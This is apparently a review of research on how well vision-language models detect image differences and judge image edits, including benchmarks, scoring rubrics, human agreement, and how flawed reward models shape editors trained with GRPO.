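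VLMs that miss differences can make image editors worse, because developers use VLMs to write instructions for the image pairs that editors train on. If an instruction leaves out a change, the editor learns to make that change unasked. Wei and colleagues had five models write instructions for the same 300,000 pairs and trained a copy of FLUX.1 Kontext on each set. The instructions from the model that was best at describing differences produced the best editor, with a quality score of 2.98. The other four editors scored between 2.11 and 2.21, so the evidence that better descriptions produce better editors comes mostly from one model.

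### Models beside people

Three other tests have human baselines. *VLM-SubtleBench* (Kim, Lee and Park, 2026) has about 13,000 questions on pairs of similar pictures, including chest X-rays and aerial photographs. A typical question is which picture shows an apple peeled more, so viewers know what to compare. People answered 95.5% correctly, and the best model, GPT-5-thinking, answered 77.8% correctly.

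In *OddGridBench*, Weng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) showed people and models a single picture of a grid of icons, all identical except one that differed slightly in colour, size, rotation or position. The task was to give the odd icon's row and column. People scored 87.5% and the best model, Qwen3-VL-32B, scored 68.1%. GPT-5 scored 28.9%, but the team ran it at a low reasoning setting and told every model that the task didn't require lengthy reasoning.

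*DiCoBench* (Li and Peng, 2026) reports the widest gap between people and models. It used large photographs, about 1,900 pixels across, in which an editor had changed less than 5% of the area. The answer options were four descriptions of a change and "no visible difference". People averaged 98.3% and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 58.1%. Those averages include tasks about what two unrelated pictures have in common, so the results for individual tasks are more useful here.

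| Task | People | Best model | Test by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which face shows more of an emotion | 93.0% | 93.1% | Kim and colleagues |
| Icon in a slightly different colour | 91.3% | 85.0% | Weng and colleagues |
| Small object replaced, added or removed | 98.9% | 89.5% | Li and Peng |
| Object appears or disappears | 97.0% | 87.5% | Kim and colleagues |
| How an object moved or turned | 95.0% | 59.9% | Kim and colleagues |
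| Icon slightly out of place | 78.0% | 39.0% | Weng and colleagues |
| Small object changes colour, shape or material | 97.6% | 49.4% | Li and Peng |
| New trace, such as a crack or footprint | 97.3% | 29.3% | Li and Peng |

Guessing would score 50% on the emotion questions, 20% on those by Li and Peng and about 2% on the icon grids.

These human scores come from people who were searching deliberately, which may explain why they seem to conflict with change blindness. Weng and colleagues used three trained evaluators, who practised first and viewed the grids on a 4K monitor. Li and Peng also tested eight doctoral students, giving two of them 30 seconds, two 60 seconds, two two minutes and two unlimited time. Accuracy rose with time and was nearly perfect without a limit. The students' lead over Gemini 3 Pro was smaller under short limits.

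Two people per condition is a tiny sample, but the pattern fits the slow searches in the flicker experiment. Paid raters usually work under time pressure, as Seo and colleagues' did. The 98.3% baseline therefore shows what people can find when they look for it. A model that scores well below that could still catch more differences than a hurried rater, though none of these tests compares the two.

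### Why models miss changes

A small object may fill only part of one patch, so the encoder could lose it before the language model compares the images. Li and Peng provide the best evidence for this explanation. For a tenth of their questions, they cropped the pictures to the relevant area and gave the crops to Qwen3-VL-8B. Its accuracy rose, and it rose further when they enlarged the crops to the size of the original pictures. Cropping removes distractions, which could explain the first gain. Enlarging the crop spreads the object over more patches without removing anything else or adding detail.

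Patches can't fully explain why models miss small differences, because some models also miss changes in grain and tint, which affect every patch. The strongest models can also work with very little detail. In *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, Wick (2026) asked models to find a red T among red Ls and black Ts, then blurred the pictures until each letter was a smear a few pixels wide. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 still found the T. But they were searching one picture for a known target, which is easier than finding an unknown difference between two.

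Clutter also makes changes harder to spot. Kim and colleagues drew pictures of plain shapes, removed one shape and asked GPT-4o which was missing. It was almost always right with four shapes or fewer, but its accuracy fell below 60% with more than 32. In the same experiments, it scored above 70% only when brightness changed by about 25% or more, and did little better than guessing when the change was 5%. GPT-4o is an old model, so newer models probably have different thresholds.

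Another proposed cause is that models in effect describe each picture in words and then compare the descriptions, which would lose whatever is hard to describe. Berman and Deng (2025), in *VLMs have Tunnel Vision*, showed models an object made of several simple shapes, then a second picture in which the whole object had moved, turned or changed size. In half the cases, one of the shapes had also shifted relative to the rest. A person who tried the task got every answer right, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini did no better than chance.

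In an easier version of the task, the object stayed in place, so any difference between the images was enough to answer the question. The three models did 12 to 17 percentage points better on this version. Berman and Deng suggest that it is easier to turn into a comparison in words. Their explanation is a guess about what happens inside the models, since matching pixels would also solve the easier version.

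The web-page results fit the same idea, because wording is easy to quote and people rarely mention line spacing. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models have trouble both perceiving and naming such properties. They also cite a 2026 paper by Shahgir and colleagues whose title states the stronger claim that these models "ignore visual detail in favor of semantic anchors", meaning things with familiar names.

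Writing more before answering usually doesn't make models worse at spotting differences, which suggests that words are not simply a bottleneck. Kim and colleagues found that GPT-5-main improved from 71.3% to 73.1% when it reasoned in writing before answering, with gains even on questions about colour and picture quality. On web pages, the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-235B found 19.3% of the changes, compared with 5.1% for the ordinary version. But when GPT-5-main had to describe the relevant differences first and answer in a second step, its score slipped to 71.0%. It often wrote that there was no difference and then answered wrongly, even though it received both pictures again, so an early written mistake seems to persist.

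As with CLIP, training on captions may also teach models to focus on objects with names and neglect appearance. In Wan and colleagues' test, the results for Grok and the three small models fit this account, since they scored 37 to 54 percentage points lower on low-level changes than on changes to objects, positions and local colours. But GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better on the low-level changes, so this type of model doesn't always neglect appearance.

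Weng and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that had found 17.1% of the odd icons, using reinforcement learning on similar grids made from a different set of icons. A correct answer earned the full reward, and choosing a nearby cell earned part of it. Training started with obvious differences and moved on to subtle ones. This training raised the model's score to 82.6%, higher than any larger model's and close to the human score.

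Some of that gain probably came from learning to report locations. Without such training, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 49.3% to 61.2% when the team also accepted cells next to the right one. Training also adjusted the encoder, so the result doesn't show whether the encoder or the language model had caused the errors, but it does show that even a very small VLM can learn to detect these differences. Kim and colleagues got a smaller improvement on photographs and other pictures. Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 1,300 of their questions raised its score from 59.4% to 69.5% and also made it slightly better at a separate test on factory defects.

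### How the failures differ from human ones

A model given two still images gets no motion signal to direct it to the change. The nearest substitute is to compute the difference between the images and show it to the model. Kim and colleagues tried this by drawing boxes around up to three areas where the pixels differed most. GPT-5-main's score on objects that appear or disappear rose from 75.4% to 86.5%, but its average over all questions barely changed because the boxes were often in the wrong place when brightness or image quality varied. Edited images pose the same problem if the editor has redrawn the whole frame.

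People and models also seem to miss different changes. People are quicker to notice changes to central objects, but GPT 5.2 showed almost the opposite pattern on Wei and colleagues' pictures. On a measure that combines completeness with accuracy, it scored 89.0 for changes to the background and 30.0 for changes in facial expression. The background changes may have been larger, so this isn't a like-for-like comparison.

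Such models can probably see expressions, since GPT-5-thinking matched people when Kim and colleagues asked which face showed more of an emotion. The two tests used different models and pictures, but the results may mean that a model can detect a new smile when a question mentions it and still leave it out of a general list of changes. Asking specifically about the face may therefore help catch an edit like Smith's.

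Models may also stop searching sooner than people when they find nothing. People take longer to confirm that a target is absent than to find one that is present. In Wick's search for the red T, GPT-5.5 showed the opposite pattern: its written reasoning grew more with each added letter when the T was present than when it was absent. This didn't hold when all the letters were black. In that case, GPT-5.5 used the most reasoning on pictures with no T.

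### Gaps that have closed and gaps that remain

The strongest models can now find a known target in a crowded picture. In Wick's search for the red T, with 32 letters on the screen, GPT-4o and o4-mini did no better than chance, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were right 98% of the time. The best models can also now easily spot strong grain over a whole picture, and they recognise most changes to lettering when the right description is among the options.

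Models still trail people most when they have to find a small change on their own, as a judge of unrequested changes must. Even when a question points to the change, they are much worse than people at identifying how an object has moved or turned. The gap is smaller, about ten percentage points, for objects that appear or disappear.

These gaps may close soon. In Wan and colleagues' test, Google's Flash models improved between versions 2.5 and 3.5 from 44.8% to 79.6% on appearing and disappearing objects, and from 26.6% to 83.1% on texture. The newest models tested date from mid-2026.

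## How vision-language models score edits, and what they overlook

Developers who use a vision-language model as a judge usually want it to score an edit or choose between two edits, rather than list the differences. To score an edit well, the judge has to detect what changed and then decide which changes are faults. When a score is inaccurate, it's impossible to tell from the score alone which step failed.

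### One judging call

Many papers score edits with VIEScore, a format that Ku and colleagues devised for judging generated images. For an edit, it works as follows:

1. A program sends the VLM the source image, the edited image, the instruction and a written rubric.
2. The VLM rates how fully the edit carries out the instruction, from 0 to 10.
3. It also rates over-editing from 0 to 10. A 10 means the editor changed no more than it had to, and a 0 means the scene is completely different.
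4. The program keeps the lower of these ratings as the score for *semantic consistency*.
5. In a separate call, the VLM sees only the edited image and rates its *perceptual quality*, meaning how natural it looks and how free it is of artifacts.
6. The program multiplies the two scores and takes the square root.

Only the over-editing rating deals specifically with unrequested changes. *PreserveReward* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses only a rating derived from this one to compare how well editors preserve a picture.

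An edit from Hong and colleagues shows how much the over-editing rating can change the final score. The instruction was to turn a woman's red scarf green. The editor also turned a man in beige into a woman in a green cloak, and badly distorted the person next to the woman with the scarf. Suppose the scarf came out well and the picture deserves a 7 for quality. A judge that notices both faults might give 10 for the instruction and 4 for over-editing, so the final score is √(4 × 7), or 5.3. If the judge misses them, it would give 10 for both, and the score rises to √(10 × 7), or 8.4.

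Real judges do miss faults of this size. *UnicEdit-10M* describes edits that received high semantic consistency scores even though a person vanished or some text changed without anyone requesting it. Because VIEScore keeps the lower rating, the judge must have rated these edits well for over-editing too. The scores dropped when the researchers asked about the unedited regions separately. They chose these cases to show the advantage of their own format, so the cases don't show how often VIEScore fails. But the result fits the cueing experiments, in which people found a change faster when told where to look.

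Even when the judge notices a fault, combining the ratings can hide it. The benchmark in *UnicEdit-10M* takes the geometric mean of scores for instruction following, preservation and visual quality. An edit that scores 10, 4 and 9 still gets a respectable 7.1 overall. OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 came first on this benchmark in English, although it had the lowest preservation score of the four closed editors tested.

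### What the rubric counts

Hong and colleagues replaced the 0 to 10 scale with four labels, because they expected models to understand words better than numbers.

| Label | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Perfect Consistency | Everything except the target looks the same |
| Single Anomaly | One other object or detail has changed, vanished or appeared |
| Multiple Anomalies | Two or more have |
| Scene Collapse | The picture shows a different kind of place or has a different artistic style |

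The edit with the green scarf is rated "Multiple Anomalies". Counting faults is less subjective than judging whether "most" of the picture survived. However, a missing cup lowers the score as much as a missing building, and two faults lower it as much as twenty.

This rubric also exempts changes that affect only the overall texture or visual effect, such as grain or a lighting filter. An editor could tint the whole picture and slightly smooth every surface without losing the top label. The prompt that Jiang and colleagues wrote for judging consistency instead tells the judge to look for shifts in colour and lighting, and for areas that have become blurry, noisy or artificially smooth. If an editor smooths a brick wall, a judge should ignore it under the first set of rules and penalise it under the second, so two papers can both report "consistency" but measure different things.

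### Sorting the differences

In tests such as VDiff-Bench, the model only has to identify a difference between two pictures, without an editing instruction. A model that judges edits must use the instruction to sort the differences it finds into requested, entailed and unrequested changes. Li and colleagues point out that it can overlook damage or penalise a change that the edit needed. It may have to look closely at one object to detect damage, and at the whole scene to decide whether a change makes sense.

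Prompts don't always help the judge separate unrequested changes from those the edit entails. Jiang and colleagues tell the judge to work out what the instruction targets, ignore that area and check that everything else is identical to the source. A judge that followed this literally would penalise entailed changes, such as the shadow of an added dog. A capable model will probably allow for the shadow anyway, but then its score depends on how it interprets the edit.

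A separate consistency score that ignores the target of an edit also misses unrequested changes to that target. In another edit from Hong and colleagues, the instruction was to turn a blue dustpan red. The editor made it red but also turned its black handle red and changed its shape to something closer to a snow shovel. Hong and colleagues count this under instruction following, with a label for edits that succeed but change too much of the target. Human annotators chose that label, but Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1, working from the full pictures, both answered "Flawless Execution".

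### An early test of missed and invented changes

Yosef and colleagues tested vision-language models from 2024 and early 2025 as judges of the edits that their crowdworkers had checked. GPT-4o was right 65.7% of the time about whether an edit had significant artifacts. Most of the other models were close to 50%, about what guessing would give.

The researchers also asked each model to list every difference between the source and the edit. A program turned each difference into three parts: the object before, the object after and the type of change. A difference counted as a match only if GPT-4o judged that its objects matched those in the human list and the type of change was the same.

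| Model | Differences listed per edit | Share of human-listed differences found | Share of its own list with no match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.8 | 12% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1.5 | 12% | 58% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 1.0 | 8% | 67% |
| InternVL3 | 3.1 | 7% | 87% |

People listed six differences on average, so GPT-4o could have found at most 30% of them, even if every item on its list had been right. Gemini 1.5 reported no differences for 24% of the edits.

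The last column may overstate how much the models invented. Yosef and colleagues call these items hallucinations, but they also count an item if the model describes a real change in the wrong direction or reports one that the crowdworkers missed. Allowing for reversed descriptions lowers the figure for Qwen2.5-VL from 58% to 52%. Nobody checked how many of the remaining items were real changes missing from the human list.

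All the models did worst on edits that removed an object and best on edits that added one. They also missed more changes and invented more in scenes with more objects. Both patterns suggest that the models were describing the edited picture more than comparing it with the source, since a removed object is visible only in the source.

### How often current models agree with people

Li and colleagues published the newest figures in November 2026. They had general-purpose VLMs score pairs of edits, made from the same picture and instruction, for how well each edit preserved the original. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model's scores rank the edits in the same order as people's scores. The main test was the consistency part of EditReward-Bench, the collection by Luo and colleagues. EditReward-Compass is a newer collection, and EBench-18K contains the edits that Xu and colleagues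 had people rate at reduced size.

| Judge | EditReward-Bench | EditReward-Compass | EBench-18K |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 82.7% | 79.7% | 77.9% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 79.0% | 81.5% | 77.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 76.9% | 75.7% | 78.1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 75.8% | 77.3% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.3% | 73.6% | 67.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 53.6% | 60.9% | 63.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.8% | 39.2% | 56.7% |

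The paper's reference for "Gemini 3.1 Flash" is the documentation for Flash-Lite, a smaller model, so that row may show Flash-Lite's scores instead. The ranking of the top models changes from one collection to the next, and no general model is clearly best. Size alone doesn't explain the differences. Qwen3.5-397B scored 60.0% on EditReward-Bench, and the newer Qwen3.8-27B, about a fifteenth of its size, scored 59.8%.

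Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy of 39.8% is worse than a coin toss, probably because of how the test treats ties. If people preferred one edit and the model gave both the same score, the model gets no credit. For example, a model that ties on 40 of 100 such pairs and picks the right edit in 40 of the other 60 has an accuracy of 40%, although it was right two-thirds of the time when its scores differed. Li and colleagues don't report how often each model tied, so Qwen3.5-9B could have judged fairly well on the pairs where its scores differed.

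Counting ties as errors is still reasonable in a test of what a judge overlooks. A judge that misses an unrequested change won't mark the edit down for it, so it is likely to give both edits the same high score. But a tie could also mean that the judge detected the change and gave it no weight, or that it found a different fault in each edit and penalized them equally.

### Scoring one edit or comparing two

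A developer can also show the judge both edits at once and ask which preserved more of the source. Jiang and colleagues tried both methods with four VLMs on the two collections called EditReward-Bench. Comparisons matched human judgments more often than separate scores did on consistency, instruction following and visual quality. The researchers randomised the order of the edits because a VLM may favour whichever picture comes first. They suggest that a model scoring one edit at a time tends to give unfamiliar edits similar scores, which makes it hard to tell which is better.

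Results from the two papers give a rough idea of how much it may help to have models compare edits rather than score them separately. On the consistency part of Luo and colleagues' collection, Qwen3-VL-8B got 72.3% when Jiang and colleagues had it compare edits, while the newer and slightly larger Qwen3.5-9B got 39.8% when Li and colleagues had it score them separately. Gemini 3 Pro got 87.3% by comparing, and the later Gemini 3.1 Pro got 73.3% by scoring. The models and prompts also differ, so the gaps can't be attributed entirely to the method. The tests themselves seem comparable, though, because a version of EditScore, a trained model that scores one edit at a time, got 57.8% in one paper and 59.1% in the other.

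Some of the advantage of comparing edits directly probably comes from having fewer ties. For example, a judge might see which edit is better in 60% of pairs and see no difference in the rest. If it scores the edits separately and ties on the rest, its accuracy is 60%. If it has to choose and guesses on the rest, it gets half of those right and reaches 80%, without seeing anything more. Jiang and colleagues allowed "Tie" as an answer, so their judges didn't have to guess, but a model that must name a winner or declare a tie may still declare fewer ties than one that gives two separate scores.

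Comparing two edits of the same picture may also help the judge notice mistakes. The edits often match in most places, so the places where they differ are good ones to check. By the same reasoning, the method is weak when both editors make the same mistake. If both whiten a woman's teeth without being asked, the judge can correctly answer that neither edit is better, and the result won't show that both changed her face.

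Comparing editors in pairs also requires more evaluations than scoring them separately. Ranking 16 editors takes 120 comparisons per test picture, versus 16 separate scores. Adding a new editor then takes only one comparison with each existing editor per picture.

On VCReward-Bench, Jiang and colleagues' expert-labelled collection, GPT-5.1 chose the same edit as the experts 76.89% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 87.13%. GPT-5.1 was best on charts (92%) and much weaker on replacing an object (68%), removing one (68%) and placing a person from a reference photo in a new scene (66%). These figures may overstate both models' ability, since the more consistent edit in this collection is never the worse one overall.

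Gemini 3 Pro was about as accurate when it wrote out its reasoning before answering, but Qwen3-VL-8B became significantly less accurate. Jiang and colleagues think the small model's written reasoning distracts it from the pictures. This would fit the earlier result in which GPT-5-main wrote that it saw no difference and then did not correct the mistake.

Judges can also disagree sharply about a well-known editor. In *UnicEdit-10M*, GPT-4.1 scored one edit at a time and gave FLUX.1 Kontext the best preservation score of nine open editors. PVC-Judge, the trained model that Jiang and colleagues used to compare edits, ranked the same editor last of 16 for consistency, behind several editors it had beaten under GPT-4.1. The two tests used different pictures and instructions, which could account for part of the reversal.

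### Small objects and scores near the ceiling

Hong and colleagues tested three ways of using a VLM to judge their small-object edits and compared the results with ratings from four human annotators. The first and simplest gave the VLM the pictures, instruction and rubric. The second let it use tools to locate an object, zoom in, crop the areas where the pixels differ and sharpen the crops. The third used target locations that people had marked by hand. For consistency, it provided the tools and covered the target in white so that the requested change couldn't affect the score.

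Judgments made with hand-marked targets agreed most with people's, followed by those made with tools alone. Judgments made with neither agreed least, whether the judge was Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-4.1. For one edit that people labelled "Multiple Anomalies", GPT-4.1 answered "Perfect Consistency" and Gemini 3 Pro found only one of the faults. With the tools, the judge gave the same label as people.

All three methods used the same underlying model, Gemini 3 Pro, so a better model can't explain the improvement. Much of the difficulty must therefore be in finding the change, at least for small objects. But the tools may help less when an editor has redrawn the whole frame. The sharpening tool is also a neural network that fills in plausible detail, so it would be a poor way to check whether an editor had smoothed someone's skin. This doesn't matter under Hong and colleagues' rubric, which doesn't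 count changes in overall texture.

Judges can also give nearly every edit full marks. *MPIE-Bench* (Lin, Du and colleagues, 2026) had ten editors put people from reference photos into scenes where they hug, carry or wrestle each other. The results often contained fused limbs, extra hands or bodies that passed through one another. Yet a VLM working from a checklist gave the three closed editors between 0.98 and 0.99 out of 1 for the interaction. It could evidently recognize a hug but overlooked these errors in the bodies.

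As an alternative to the VLM, Lin and colleagues used a program that reconstructs each person as a 3D body. One score falls if part of a human-looking shape doesn't belong to any complete body. The other, for interaction, falls if the bodies overlap too much or stand too far apart for the contact requested. The same three editors got interaction scores of 0.61, 0.68 and 0.72. In a study with five raters, both scores followed human judgment more closely than the VLM's did.

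The 0.98 and 0.61 scores use different scales, and the program's score can drop when it fails to detect a person, so the gap doesn't mean that the VLM missed 37% of the faults. Most of these errors are requested changes done badly rather than unrequested changes. They matter here because an edit can pass a checklist that covers what the user wanted but has no question that would reveal the damage. Once every editor scores 0.98 or 0.99, the score is also useless for choosing between them.

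### Similar averages, different judgments

Liu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini judge the same edits as their human raters, using the same questions. They describe the judge as closely aligned with people, largely because the average scores differ by less than one point on most questions.

The judge's preservation scores in particular were too high. People gave an average of 4.8 for whether the unedited regions had stayed the same, and the judge gave 5.8. The averages for whether people, animals and objects had kept their identity were 5.3 from people and 6.5 from the judge. The identity gap was widest for edits that changed the number of objects, which people rated 4.2 and the judge rated 6.4.

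The judge and people agreed poorly on individual edits. Liu and colleagues tried three versions of the judge's prompt. For identity, the correlations between the judge's ratings and people's were −0.07, −0.01 and 0.15, so the judge's ratings were almost no help in predicting which edits people thought had changed someone's identity. The correlations were higher for unchanged regions, from 0.24 to 0.42. The prompt that did best on both measures grouped its questions by category and included detailed rubrics and examples.

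For unchanged regions, the mean squared error between the judge's ratings and people's was between 2.3 and 3.1, depending on the prompt. A program that gave every edit a 5 would have had an error of roughly 1.3, estimated from the published averages and spreads of the human ratings. The judge did worse because its scores were too high on average and only loosely followed people's.

The researchers also checked pairs of edits that people had rated more than two points apart, which should be easy to order. With the three prompts, the judge correctly ordered 45%, 52% and 64% of these pairs when scoring unchanged regions, and 26%, 16% and 50% when scoring identity. The 26% and 16% are far enough below half to suggest that tied scores counted as errors here too. Unlike the pairs in EditReward-Bench, these were edits of different pictures, so the judge had to apply the same standard to both. GPT-5-mini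 is a small model from 2025, and the study covers only 100 edits by one editor, so the results don't describe current judges.

### When people miss the same changes

Almost every accuracy figure for a judge measures its agreement with human raters. A judge, like a similarity metric, therefore scores lower when it detects a change the raters missed and higher when it misses the same changes they did.

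Suppose a collection has 1,000 pairs of edits, and in 100 of them one editor has slightly smoothed a face. The raters don't notice the smoothing and, because the face looks good, pick that edit as the better preserved. A judge that catches every change will choose the other edit in those 100 pairs, so its agreement with the raters will be 90%. A judge with the same blind spot as the raters will score 100%. Choosing between judges by their agreement with people would then favour the one that misses the smoothing.

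This is arguably less serious than it sounds. To prefer one edit for its consistency, a rater normally has to see something wrong with the other. Raters who miss a change will often call the edits equal or disagree, and Jiang and colleagues exclude pairs without a preference from VCReward-Bench. Missed changes will therefore remove many pairs from a test without reversing their labels. Labels are most likely to be wrong when the missed change also makes the picture more attractive, as smoother skin can.

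Agreement between a judge and human raters is therefore more informative when it is low. If people reliably see that one edit is worse and the judge doesn't, the judge has probably missed something or weighed it very differently. High agreement shows that the judge handles the changes people notice, but it gives little information about the changes they miss. This holds even when the raters agree closely with each other. Hong and colleagues' annotators reached 0.92 for consistency on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, allows for chance agreement. But they had practised together on 100 edits, and the rubric didn't require them to judge texture and lighting, where they would have been most likely to miss changes.

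A vision-language model used to predict whether viewers will be satisfied with an edit can reasonably ignore changes they don't notice. But ignoring those changes is a poor way to protect the person in the photograph, who may immediately see what strangers missed. It is also a poor standard for a picture that will be edited many more times, because small changes can accumulate.

A developer also cannot assume that the model is right whenever it disagrees with people. Seo and colleagues' models may have overstated skin lightening, and Liu and colleagues' judge reported less damage than people did.

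Planted changes would avoid the problem, as they would for human raters. The judge would score both the clean edit and a copy with an added change, so no rater would have to notice anything. None of the judging tests described here does this. Asking the judge to list the changes as well as score the edit would help distinguish the possible failures. If the score stays the same and the added change is missing from the list, the judge probably didn't detect it. If the change is listed, the judge detected it but didn't count it as a fault. If a copy with an added change such as smoother skin repeatedly scores higher than the clean edit, the judge's scoring favours the change, whether or not the change is listed.

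## How training on a reward that misses changes shapes an image editor

When a developer uses a judge only to rank finished editors, a missed change makes the ranking less accurate but does not affect the editors. If the judge's score is the training reward, the same mistake can alter every edit the editor makes afterwards.

### From a group of edits to an update

Li and colleagues trained an image editor with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method first developed for language models. So did Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EditScore*. GRPO works broadly like the training Chen and colleagues used, reinforcing candidate edits that score above their group's average. Li and colleagues used 16 candidates per instruction, and Luo and colleagues used 12. The candidates differ because the method adds fresh random noise at every denoising step.

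The program converts each edit's score, r, into an *advantage*, which measures how far the edit is above or below the rest of its group:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes denoising steps more likely if they led to an edit with a positive advantage, and less likely if they led to one with a negative advantage. It limits the size of each adjustment and penalises the editor for moving far from its starting point.

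Suppose the instruction is to add a hat and the reward runs from 0 to 1. Of 16 edits, eight have a good hat and score 0.8, and eight have a poor hat and score 0.6. Half of the edits in each set also have smoother skin, which nobody requested. The table shows the advantages when the smoothing has no effect on the reward, when it goes undetected but adds 0.05 because the picture looks better, and when it still adds 0.05 but is detected and penalized by 0.5.

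| Edit (four of each) | Ignored | Missed, adds 0.05 | Noticed, net loss of 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good hat, smoothed skin | +1.00 | +1.21 | −0.51 |
| Good hat, original skin | +1.00 | +0.73 | +1.32 |
| Poor hat, smoothed skin | −1.00 | −0.73 | −1.32 |
| Poor hat, original skin | −1.00 | −1.21 | +0.51 |

If the reward doesn't account for smoothing, the smoothed edits have an average advantage of zero, so training leaves smoothing about as common as it was. With the extra 0.05, their average advantage is +0.24, so smoothing becomes more common. When the judge detects the smoothing, the average falls to −0.91, a penalty large enough that training favours a poor hat on an untouched face over a good hat on a smoothed one.

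A change can also spread without affecting the score. Each edit gets one score for the whole picture, and training reinforces everything in a high-scoring edit. Suppose six of the eight edits with good hats also have a repainted wall, but only two of the eight with poor hats do. This could easily happen if redrawing more of the picture produces better hats. The repainted edits then get an average advantage of (6 − 2) / 8, or +0.5, even though the reward doesn't measure changes to the wall.

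### When an unrequested change pays

The judge will usually catch a given kind of change some of the time. If smoothing raises the quality score by 0.05 and costs 0.5 when noticed, its average effect on the reward is:

0.05 − 0.5 × (probability of being noticed)

Smoothing raises the average reward whenever the judge notices it less than 10% of the time. At 5%, smoothing gains 0.025 on average, and at 20% it loses 0.05. The break-even rate is the gain divided by the penalty, so a judge that deducts only 0.1 would have to notice half of all cases to cancel the gain.

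A judge can do well on average and still be poor at detecting one kind of change, so the detection rate that matters is the one for that particular kind. In the DiffSpot test of web pages, for instance, most models were far worse at detecting changes to line spacing than to other properties.

GRPO can make the break-even rate higher than this calculation suggests. When the judge detects smoothing in half of a group, the standard deviation of the scores rises, and dividing by it shrinks the penalty. In the hat example, if the judge detects either all the smoothing in a group or none of it, training favors smoothing until the judge detects it in about 21% of groups.

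At the other extreme, if every edit in a group gets the same score, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the editor. A judge that gives nearly every edit full marks is therefore a poor reward as well as a poor test. Luo and colleagues found some evidence that the spread of scores matters. They trained two reward models on the same edits, one with labels from GPT-4.1 and the other with labels from GPT-5. The two were almost equally accurate, but the GPT-4.1 model's scores varied more, and the editor trained on it did slightly better on a benchmark (6.38 against 6.29 out of 10). A wider scale alone can't explain the gain, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it out. The GPT-4.1 model may have given different scores to edits that the other scored alike, or the small gain may be due to chance.

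### How EditScore combines its ratings

EditScore is the reward model that Luo and colleagues built by fine-tuning a vision-language model on GPT-4.1's scores. It uses the VIEScore format on a scale from 0 to 25, and writes a short explanation before giving its ratings. The reward is the geometric mean of the scores for semantic consistency (SC) and perceptual quality (PQ):

reward = √(SC × PQ)

Because the scores are multiplied, an attractive picture that gets 0 for semantic consistency (SC) gets a reward of 0. Otherwise, higher perceptual quality (PQ) can make up for lower consistency. An edit with an SC of 20 and a PQ of 16 scores 17.9, and so does one with an SC of 16 and a PQ of 20. An editor can therefore damage the original picture without losing reward, as long as the result looks good enough to make up for it.

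Semantic consistency (SC) has the same problem on a smaller scale, since one number covers both following the instruction and preserving the rest of the image. VIEScore uses the lower of its ratings for success and over-editing. Luo and colleagues don't say whether EditScore does too, but if it does, an edit rated 15 for success has an SC of 15 whether its over-editing rating is 25 or 15. The lower over-editing rating reflects much more damage, but the reward is the same. Averaging the two ratings would let success at the requested change offset damage to the rest of the image.

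EditScore also misses some changes. In one published example, the instruction was "Make the man handsome" and the editor slightly smoothed his skin. EditScore's output described no visible difference and gave the edit 0 for semantic consistency. Here the miss lowered the reward because the smoothing was relevant to the instruction. If the instruction had been to add a hat, the same miss would have left the smoothing unpenalized. Luo and colleagues reduced such errors by averaging four runs of the model, which raised its agreement with people from 28% to 57% of pairs of beautified portraits.

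They then used several reward models to train OmniGen2, an open-source editor. The table gives its overall score on GEdit-Bench, out of 10, and two scores from another test set, Emu Edit, for how similar the edited images are to their sources.

| Reward used in training | GEdit-Bench | CLIP similarity | DINO similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.28 | 0.876 | 0.822 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a general model | 6.42 | 0.871 | 0.814 |
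| EditScore-7B, average of four runs | 6.68 | 0.900 | 0.870 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.73 | 0.884 | 0.843 |

With the general model as its reward, the editor's overall score rose, but its edits became slightly less similar to their sources. With EditScore as the reward, both the score and the similarity rose. Higher similarity could mean that the editor was doing less of what users asked. However, a CLIP score for how well each edit matched a caption of the intended result barely changed, from 0.309 before training to 0.310 after. This is some evidence that the editor still followed requests, although CLIP can miss a small edit that failed.

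In *Trust Your Critic*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen-Image-Edit-2509 with Qwen3-VL-32B, another general model, as the reward, and a higher overall score hid a similar loss. On GEdit-Bench, semantic consistency fell from 8.15 to 7.94, but visual quality rose from 7.86 to 8.16, so the overall score rose from 7.54 to 7.65. Semantic consistency covers both following the instruction and preserving the rest of the image, so the figures don't show which of them got worse.

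### One editor and seven rewards

Li and colleagues made the most direct comparison of rewards. They trained Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1 separately with each of seven reward models, including two versions of their own PreserveReward, which was trained to score preservation. GPT-6.1-Sol then compared the source and edited images and rated how well each editor had preserved what should have stayed the same. Ratings are out of 10 for GEdit-Bench and out of 5 for KRIS-Bench, which tests edits that require knowledge or reasoning.

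| Reward model | GEdit-Bench v1 | GEdit-Bench v2 | KRIS-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 8.86 | 8.83 | 3.67 |
| PreserveReward-27B | 8.99 | 9.02 | 4.07 |
| PreserveReward-9B | 8.95 | 8.94 | 3.86 |
| EditScore-7B | 8.93 | 8.92 | 3.62 |
| EditScore-72B | 8.73 | 8.70 | 3.28 |
| FIRM-8B | 8.75 | 8.61 | 3.41 |
| RationalRewards-8B-Edit | 8.47 | 8.29 | 3.33 |
| UnifiedReward-2.0-9B | 8.57 | 8.21 | 3.85 |

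Training with four of the five existing reward models made the editor worse at preservation on both versions of GEdit-Bench. UnifiedReward lowered the preservation rating the most on version 2, from 8.83 to 8.21. Some of the largest drops with UnifiedReward were on requests that should leave most of the picture unchanged. The rating for removing an object fell from 8.79 to 7.45 on version 1, and the rating for adding one fell from 9.61 to 8.53 on version 2.

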